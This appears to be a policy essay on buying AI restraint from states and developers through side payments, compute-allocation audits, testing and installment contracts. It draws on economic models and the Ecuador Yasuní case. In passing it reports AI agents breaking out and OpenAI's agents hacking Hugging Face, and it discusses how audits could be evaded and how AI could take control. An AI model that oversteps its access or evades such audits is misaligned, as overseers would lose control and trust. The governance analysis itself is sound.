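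One reply is that extortion only transfers money. If bargaining uses no resources, the laundry pays, nobody lights the fire, and society as a whole loses nothing. This may defend the Coase theorem, but the laundry's owner still loses money. The reply also assumes that making a threat uses no resources. In a 1987 lecture on blackmail, Coase pointed out that a blackmailer puts effort into gathering information that nobody will use once the victim has paid. A state that drew up plans, hired engineers and poured concrete for an AI program it didn't want would waste far more.

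A better reply is that other governments can refuse to pay and expect the extorting state to give up, since in the earlier example it would lose $30 billion by building its program. But the state can make its threat believable by spending most of the money first. Once it has spent $35 billion of the $40 billion, finishing costs only $5 billion and earns $10 billion, so it would go ahead. It would then have to collect more than $35 billion to end up better off than if it had never started. That is a large gamble, but it could pay off against a government that values the state's restraint at hundreds of billions.

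Within a country, the law can also punish extortion, but no court can do that between states, and a payer often can't tell who is bluffing. A hidden pessimist, who pretends not to see the danger, and an extorter, who pretends that its project is worth building, both overstate how willing they are to go ahead. North Korea does not fit the definition of extortion neatly, since its plutonium reactor was running before anyone offered it oil.

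### Why a buyer waits and a seller destroys

A sincere seller can also end up doing the damage, even when both sides would gain from a deal. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, explains this with a forest whose owner would profit from cutting it down and whose neighbor would lose even more. Unlike a buyer of ordinary goods, who wants to take them home, the neighbor only wants the forest left standing, and gets that without paying until the owner cuts it.

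If the owner expects the neighbor to pay soon, it will wait for the money instead of cutting, so the neighbor has no need to pay. But if the neighbor never pays, the owner will cut, and a neighbor who is sure of that will hurry to pay. Therefore, in the only stable outcome, the neighbor pays with some probability each period, and the owner cuts with some probability if it has not been paid.

The two invented states from earlier show how badly this can turn out. B needs $280 billion to give up its program, and A would lose $1 trillion if B went ahead. If both value a dollar next year at 95 cents today, Harstad's formulas give these chances for three possible prices.

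| Price | Chance each year that A pays | Chance each year that B goes ahead if A has not paid | Chance that A pays before B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 74% | 2% | 99% |
| $600 billion | 5% | 7% | 41% |
| $900 billion | 2% | 31% | 7% |

At $600 billion, both states would gain hundreds of billions from a deal, yet B probably goes ahead. A higher price makes A more inclined to wait, so B has to be more threatening to get A to pay at all. Charging more doesn't help B, which can expect about $295 billion at all three prices, because A is less likely to pay a higher price.

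B gains by making its program more profitable. Each extra $1 billion the program is worth to B raises B's expected payoff by about $1.05 billion, even if A pays and B never runs the program. A forest owner can do the same by building logging roads. Harstad's theory therefore predicts moral hazard as well as destruction, since the seller invests in the harmful activity to make the buyer take it seriously. Harstad also finds that more cutting occurs when several buyers are interested, presumably because each hopes another will pay. If the seller sets the price and both sides are patient, the forest is certain to disappear.

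Harstad mentions a case from the Solomon Islands, where villagers had agreed with a conservation group to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. When little of the money arrived, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

The theory fits some kinds of AI restraint better than others. A forest stays the same while the buyer hesitates, but an AI program usually advances, so the buyer loses something every month it waits and has a stronger reason to pay early. The theory fits best when a state could start something dangerous but has not, such as handing all of its AI research over to AI systems, because the buyer can put off paying for that kind of restraint until it is too late.

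### Ecuador's offer not to drill

Ecuador made a very large offer of this kind in 2007. President Rafael Correa proposed to leave roughly 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, a part of the Amazon with exceptional wildlife and groups of people who avoid outsiders. In return, he asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. A trust fund administered by the UN Development Programme opened in 2010.

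Correa gave up in August 2013, when the fund had received only about $13 million. Ecuador started pumping the oil in 2016.

Ecuador's case follows Harstad's theory closely. For six years the oil stayed in the ground whether or not anyone paid, so donors gained nothing by paying early. There were many possible donors, and Ecuador had set the price. Ecuador also kept planning to drill while it waited, as a seller should under the theory, but the threat did not produce the money.

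But the theory assumes that the buyer values the restraint at more than its price, and the donors may not have valued it that much. Other countries could have pumped more oil to replace Ecuador's, and a future government could have broken Correa's promise. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute partly because other oil producers might then ask for the same deal. These concerns would have kept the fund nearly empty even if no donor had been waiting for a better moment to pay. The case is consistent with Harstad's explanation but cannot confirm it.

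Ecuador's request was not extortion, because the oil was worth billions and the government did drill when the money didn't arrive. In a 2023 referendum, about 59% of voters chose to stop the drilling without any payment, though the government took a year to close the first well. Foreign donors could not have secured that result with money, and Correa's government had no reason to hold a referendum while it was asking for $3.6 billion.

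### When the hope of payment prevents free restraint

Some governments limit a harmful activity without payment, because they care about the harm or want to avoid the disapproval that comes with refusing. In *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (1997), Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider found that the prospect of payment makes such governments less willing to commit themselves, and that total emissions can be higher with payments than without them.

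Suppose each of five countries would lose $10 billion by pausing its AI program and gain $6 billion in safety, while refusing when others pause would cost it $7 billion in goodwill. All five pause, because losing $4 billion is better than losing $7 billion. Then a worried government offers $15 billion to any country that refuses to pause unpaid, though it has only $45 billion, enough for three. A country that holds out and gets paid ends up $4 billion ahead, even after losing the goodwill. With a 60% chance of payment, a country that holds out loses $0.4 billion on average, which is still better than losing $4 billion by pausing unpaid. All five therefore hold out. The government spends $45 billion to get three of them to pause and the other two carry on, when all five would have paused without the offer.

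AI developers could react in the same way. OpenAI paused training without payment after its agents broke out in July 2026, and Anthropic offered on its own to admit outside evaluators. If either had expected a large payment for these steps, its directors would have had a duty to shareholders to at least consider waiting. A payer could remove the reward for delay by promising that those who act early will later get the same terms as those who hold out, though this would cost more.

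### Cut-off dates and closed lists

A cut-off date like the ozone fund's removes the reason to expand only if it has passed before managers hear of it. The carbon scheme got the timing wrong because it was announced in 2003 but counted production through 2004. Munnings and colleagues conclude that a scheme should not become public while participants can still influence their baselines. The pacing debate has been prominent since the summer of 2026, so a cut-off date for AI would have to be earlier than that.

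An old cut-off date works badly when an industry is growing quickly. Suppose a developer had 100,000 chips on that date and would have had 400,000 two years later. A payer that counts only the 100,000 covers a quarter of what the developer gives up. The refrigerant plants accepted an outdated limit because destroying the gas cost them almost nothing, but an AI developer would refuse one because restraint costs it nearly as much as the payer offers. The payer would then have to include a growth forecast, which would tempt developers to exaggerate their expected growth, much as forest projects overstated their baselines.

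A closed list names the recipients and promises that nobody else will ever be paid. This removes the incentive to enter the industry for the payments, and a state without an AI program has no reason to announce one. The carbon scheme's list did stop new plants from collecting credits, but those plants released their HFC-23 into the air. As Carbon Market Watch (2010) warned, operators also had a reason to keep old plants running, because newer, cleaner replacements could not earn credits. A struggling AI developer might likewise stay in business to keep collecting payments.

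A fixed list of recipients has Calel's problem too. If a newcomer builds something dangerous enough, the payer will want to pay it, even after promising to pay only those on the list. The payer must therefore be able to stop newcomers with a threat instead of a payment.

### Buying assets instead of promises

A payer can also buy what the recipient would need to do harm. *Buy Coal!* (Harstad, 2012) proposes this for climate policy. When some countries burn less coal, its price falls and other countries burn more. If they mine less coal instead, the price rises and other countries mine more. Harstad suggests that countries trying to cut emissions buy foreign coal deposits that are barely worth mining and leave them in the ground. These deposits are cheap because their owners would earn little from them, and they are the ones that owners would start mining if the price rose slightly.

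A purchase like this avoids many of the problems in this section. The payer doesn't need to predict what the seller will do, because the seller can no longer mine a deposit it has sold. The seller also cannot collect again for the same coal. Harstad concedes in the article on hostages that a buyer may fear a foreign government will take the property back.

Coal deposits are limited in number, but factories keep making AI chips. If a payer bought chips and locked them away, the price would rise and manufacturers would expand production, much as payments attract more polluters. The supply of chip factories is more limited, like that of coal deposits, because a new factory takes years to build. A payer could reserve part of the factories' output several years ahead and leave it unused. This would slightly slow every developer, including any that had refused to negotiate, but only until new factories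 opened.

### Penalties and low prices

Penalties make a threat less profitable, but a weak penalty can backfire. Suppose A threatens trade measures that would cost B $100 billion if B went ahead with its program. B would then accept as little as $180 billion to give up the program, instead of $280 billion, and the price would fall from $600 billion to about $544 billion if the two split the gains as before. A would pay less, but it would also feel less pressure to pay, and by Harstad's formulas the chance that it ever does so would fall from 41% to 32%. Harstad makes the same point about boycotts, which cost the seller more than they benefit the buyer.

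A penalty of more than $280 billion would make B stop without payment. Penalties of that relative size are realistic against small states and new companies, which depend on foreign chips. The extorting state with $10 billion in expected revenue would give up if chip exporters refused to sell to it. Such a refusal and a closed list together let a payer reward a few recipients without inviting more.

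A low price prevents abuse better than a weak penalty does, because it leaves the recipient little profit from expanding. In the table above, it also raises the chance of a deal from 41% to 99%. Munnings et al. and Calel suggest that governments should have paid the refrigerant plants the cost of burning the gas, as the ozone fund pays factories, instead of rewarding them with credits. But that works only if the payer can check the cost, which is hard for AI restraint because the cost is mostly lost future profit.

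### When the recipient is a leading AI power

The United States and China would be unlikely to extort payments. Both already have large AI programs that they want for their own reasons, and both are building about as fast as they can get chips and electricity, which leaves less room to expand for the sake of a payment. The larger danger is that a deal with either would encourage smaller states to start AI programs in order to be paid. Limiting payments to a closed list of the leading powers would remove much of that incentive. If the two powers agreed, they could also deny chips to anyone who tried to join the list.

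Penalties would do little against the leading powers. No coalition could impose a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars on the United States or China without suffering badly too, and a smaller penalty could make a deal less likely. Neither government would sell the assets that give it an advantage, although it might sell spare or outdated ones. A cut-off date would work only if it allowed for growth, since both countries' computing power is increasing quickly.

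The most promising safeguard against bluffing may be to offer restraint instead of money. For example, the United States could promise to hold back its own AI developers for as long as China does the same. This offer would attract few extorters, because a state without a serious AI program would have little use for an American pause. It is worth most to a government that is in the race and fears losing it. But the United States would give up part of its lead. If it promised to hold back in proportion to what China gives up, China would also have a reason to exaggerate its plans. A fixed limit that applies equally to both countries would remove that reason.

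## Verifying what was bought

A payer that buys restraint has to check whether the restraint happened, whether it would have happened without the payment, whether the work moved to someone else, and whether the recipient can undo it. Buyers of forest protection face the last three problems, known as additionality, leakage and permanence, but they can at least check by satellite whether the trees are standing. A data center can use about as much electricity answering customers' questions as training a new model, so outsiders may not be able to detect a pause in training.

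The table gives rough answers for a company that lets auditors in.

| Question | Delay | Testing | Capability not built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Partly answerable, from records of how the company uses its chips | Answerable, from the testers' report | Partly answerable, by checking limits on the work that would lead to it |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Mostly unanswerable, because it depends on a forecast | Usually answerable, from what the company allowed before | Mostly unanswerable |
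| Did the work move elsewhere? | Answerable only late, when a rival releases a model | Testing moves little work | Answerable only late |
| Can the recipient undo it? | Yes, perhaps very quickly | No, but new models make the report out of date | Yes, perhaps very quickly |

### Cheaper restraint is harder to check

The easiest pause to check is one in which the recipient switches off its data centers. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for checking subtler limits are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. The recipient would lose most of its revenue during the pause, and the payer would have to make up the loss.

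A less expensive pause would let the chips run, but only to serve customers with existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests this as a stopgap that the US government could impose on its own companies with little preparation. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the work on a permitted model and compare the results. Lui (2026) mentions this method in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, but warns against relying on inference verification alone. Checking training, for example that no run exceeds an agreed amount of computing, is probably harder but lets some development continue. The recipient should therefore ask for less money, though the payer has to trust more complicated evidence.

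A 2025 brief from the UN's scientific advisory board lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. This claim holds better for a cooperative company than for a rival state. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that current AI chips provide little usage data an outsider can trust, because a capable owner can tamper with the chips. Checking only totals, such as the split between training and serving customers, would probably not be enough either, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. A government will probably be able to buy verifiable restraint from companies in its own country sooner than from another great power.

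### Accounting for every chip

The most detailed published verification method for companies is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a November proposal from the AI Futures Project. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then limit the share that goes to *capabilities research*, work that makes AI more capable.

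Each company would keep a database of every job its chips run. For a research job, the database records who owns it, which chips it used and when, and the code and data involved. It also links the job to any AI agent that started it and to any other jobs the job launched, because agents now do much of the work. For customer traffic, the database records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the results.

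Chips differ in speed, so the company converts the hours into a common unit. An hour on a chip four times as fast as the reference chip counts as four hours. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its capacity sat idle. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented company before and after it accepts a limit.

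| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This kind of restraint should cost a payer less than a shutdown, because much of the freed capacity can earn money. Companies can also report the cost of serving customers separately from their other compute costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing already does this.

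Larsen and Dean suggest a public disclosure every two weeks of the estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research. The auditor would choose these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power reported as other work went to capabilities research, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%. In either case, a reader would still have to recognize the project from its description.

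False figures should also have legal consequences. Larsen and Dean would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's 2025 law requires of frontier developers, then move them into financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. Executives who could be liable for errors would have a strong reason to check the figures.

### Who checks, and what counts as capabilities research

According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an auditor has to establish that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that there is no significant computing it cannot see. Better access inside a company helps mainly with the first of these.

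AI Futures Project lists several possible auditors, including a government agency, representatives of other companies, and private bodies certified by the government, like the firms that inspect ships. The auditors would work inside the company, as Anthropic's embedded evaluators do. AI systems could help, and might protect trade secrets better than human auditors, because the company could erase the systems' memory afterward.

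The auditor's funding matters too. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California lawmakers passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. It also notes that OpenAI paid for the AI credits METR used to investigate the hack of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents had carried out. A side payment makes this conflict of interest easy to avoid, because the payer can pay the auditor directly and already has a budget and an interest in an honest answer. If the payer is a rival developer, though, the auditor should pass on only the shares and the verdict, so that the rival doesn't also get trade secrets.

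Sorting the jobs is the most subjective part. Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and concede they cannot give a crisp definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety research and for serving customers, but would still rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They also ignore activities that use very little computing power.

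A payer might gladly accept that bias. But some of the recipient's safety research would count against its limit, so it would either cut that research or ask for more money.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal avoids most of the sorting by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used the computing power reserved for safety to advance capabilities would fund that work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies would keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The proposal therefore starts with a small share of computing power, such as 5%, and lets auditors approve exceptions.

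### A 15% limit and a 6% error

Larsen and Dean judge the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it had agreed to. To be confident that a company used no more than 15%, a payer would have to set the limit at 9%, and the recipient would charge more for that.

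They roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the time to put a longer-lasting agreement in place. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

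Lifland says the limit covers research as well as large training runs because researchers would otherwise keep finding better methods while training is postponed. The company could then apply those methods all at once when training resumes.

A buyer who wants a developer to forgo a capability, such as fully automated AI research, could instead limit which models may help with research. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to decide whether a use of a model counts as AI research, which AI Futures Project considers doable with some iteration. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, forum contributors elifland and romeo (2026) judge limits on computing power to be about as good as this delay or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

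The limit on newer models can be easier to buy when the two sides disagree about how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a risk optimist expects the newest models to make its researchers 5% faster than nine-month-old ones would, while the pessimist expects them to double the researchers' speed. The optimist should sell the limit cheaply because it sees only a minor nuisance, while the pessimist expects the limit to halve the pace of the most dangerous work. AI Futures Project likewise suggests that skeptics of rapid self-improvement may be open to the idea. A developer that demanded a very high price would reveal that it expected AI to speed up its research a great deal. It might still think the result would be safe, so the price would be an imperfect sign of hidden pessimism.

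### Why nobody can agree on a forecast

Even perfect records of what a recipient did would not show what it would have done without the payment. To estimate that, forecasters have to extend a trend, and the trend is in dispute. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that three of four measures of AI capability show progress speeding up compared with a straight line fitted to data since 2023. Several curves fit each measure about equally well, so Epoch AI cannot give a precise growth rate.

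In 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually close look at its rate of progress. METR staff worked there from August to late October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement, a combined index of test scores, gave 1.9 times. Other analyses of the same data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

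How much delay a payer gets depends heavily on where the true figure falls in this range. Suppose a dangerous capability is one year away at the old pace, a payer buys a slowdown, and the developer reaches the capability after twelve months. If the developer would otherwise have worked at 1.1 times the old pace, it would have arrived in just under eleven months, and the payer has gained about five weeks. At 2.9 times, it would have arrived in about four months, and the payer has gained almost eight months. The observed outcome is the same in both cases, even though the second delay is about seven times as long.

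The developer knows more than anyone else about which figure is right. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, and would be stronger if the reader were a rival negotiating a price. But access to the redacted evidence would not settle the question either, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

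People who can see only released models may misjudge the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the models that Anthropic had used only internally rules that view out.

A company's published estimates also depend on what it expects readers to do with them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded that factor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible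 that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

A company has a reason to report modest progress when it faces a safety threshold, and rapid progress when it is selling a delay. Both reports could be honest, because the evidence is ambiguous enough to support a range of figures. A payer could therefore base its forecast on what the developer told regulators. As with a cut-off date, this works only if the figures predate any talk of payment.

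A company's use of its own chips is easier to forecast than its progress. If a developer has spent about two thirds of its computing power on capabilities research for several years, a fall to 15% within a few months would be surprising without a payment. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since a company gaining customers quickly may move chips to serve them, but auditors could see how quickly the share was falling before the payment. The buyer therefore has good reason to pay for a limit on inputs and let each side estimate the resulting delay privately.

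### Dry tinder

A deal can also make the race that follows it more dangerous. Plan A is a proposal for a US–China slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause to fuel stacked around a fire.

Under Plan A, software progress pauses around 2030 while the world keeps building chips. Forethought expects computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's creators estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies could also publish new algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use, and someone who broke the deal could use them all at once.

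Shorter deals have a milder version of the problem. Suppose a payer buys a two-year halt in software progress while computing power grows fivefold each year, the rate Forethought uses for the early 2030s. By the end there would be 25 times as much computing power, and by the same estimate an explosion that would have taken a year would take five or six weeks. The payer would have gained two years of preparation but lost more than ten months from the period when people would most need time to react. That could still be a good trade if safety researchers used the two years well.

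The value of the trade also depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Forethought points out that if disaster is already 99% likely, a faster intelligence explosion can hardly make things worse. But if the chance of extinction is 10% because a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion, stockpiling chips could raise that chance a lot. A pessimist may therefore accept a buildup that would alarm someone who thinks the world is fairly safe without a deal.

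Forethought also doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centers. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect a cheater, because a country that caught its rival cheating would have to attack, knowing that the rival would destroy its data centers in return.

Forethought leans toward the opposite approach of halting chip production and letting software improve slowly. Countries could add chips later, whereas persuading them to scrap valuable data centers would be very hard. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and better software may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. A payer that buys only a cut in the share of computing power used for research should at least notice that the total is growing.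 A company that cuts that share from 66% to 15% still uses more computing power for research if its total grows fivefold.

How a deal ends also affects the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nuclear, biological-weapons and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing a surge. Finke envisions raising the limit in steps. Finke also recommends four months' notice for withdrawals, because the other countries would need time to respond and the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months.

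### A record and an absence

Testing a model avoids several of these difficulties because the payer receives scores, a description of the methods and a judgment, all of which other experts can criticize. When the payer buys a delay, it can collect only evidence that something did not happen, and one undiscovered project would make all of that evidence misleading.

It is also easier to tell whether a payment caused a test. If a risk optimist has always refused outside testers and admits them once someone pays, the payment very probably made the difference. The payer would get much less from a developer that already allows testing for free. For example, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement before the model's release.

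That assessment also shows how limited a record can be. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had ten business days to run its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A payer's contract could require longer access and a full report that the developer cannot edit. The report could go to a trusted reader to protect the developer's secrets.

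Alarming test results may also lead a sincere optimist to hold back without being paid, while reassuring ones may lead the pessimist to buy less. A pause provides no such evidence unless researchers use the time to look for it, so a payer with a limited budget might buy tests first.

### Paying in installments

Suppose a payer offers a developer $12 billion to limit capabilities research to 15% of its computing power for a year, then raise the share in steps over six months. The payer also wants four rounds of testing. These figures are invented.

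| Payment | What has to happen first | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The auditor counts the developer's chips, and the logs run for a month | $1 billion |
| Every two weeks for a year | The auditor confirms that the share was no more than 15% | 26 × $300 million = $7.8 billion |
| Every three months | Testers examine the most capable internal model and deliver a full report | 4 × $300 million = $1.2 billion |
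| Final | The six-month exit ends and the auditor has found no breach | $2 billion |

Each payment depends on something a person can observe, as the payments for Russian uranium depended on measured deliveries. The money for testing does not depend on the results, so the developer has no financial reason to want a flattering report. The final payment keeps some money at stake during the exit, whereas the ozone fund had nothing left to withhold when CFC-11 production resumed in China.

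The auditor will sometimes raise a false alarm. If each two-week check has a 2% chance of wrongly suggesting a breach, an honest developer has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. A contract that ended at the first alarm would therefore often punish developers who had complied, but accepting every explanation would remove the deterrent against cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its typical errors, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. In this schedule, a neutral third party could hold that period's $300 million after an alarm until the auditor reached a finding. A small overshoot could reduce the payment in proportion.

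It is harder to decide how much money to hold back. Suppose that secretly breaking the limit is worth $5 billion to the developer, that the auditor would catch it half the time, and that the developer would then lose every remaining payment. The developer has a financial reason to comply only while at least $10 billion is still to come. In this schedule, the remaining money falls below that after eight weeks. If the auditor caught nine breaches in ten, about $5.6 billion would be enough, and the schedule would deter cheating for 32 weeks.

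The payer could hold back more of the price until the end, preferably in escrow so that the developer does not have to trust the payer with most of it. Better auditing also helps because it reduces the amount the payer needs to hold back.

The checks would leave some things unverified even if everyone paid on time. The auditor can count the chips that the developer declares, but cannot be sure that no others exist. Researchers can develop ideas without much computing power and use them when the limit rises. The checks also do not show whether another developer used the year to catch up, or whether this one had been planning to slow down anyway.

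Within one country, the law can help verify limits even when some chips are undeclared. A large hidden project would need many staff, and AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify some limits if the government imposed harsh penalties. The law would do little to deter a government that ran such a project itself. A payer dealing with another state would have to estimate the number of hidden chips from chip sales, satellite images and intelligence, and offer less to account for any it could not rule out.
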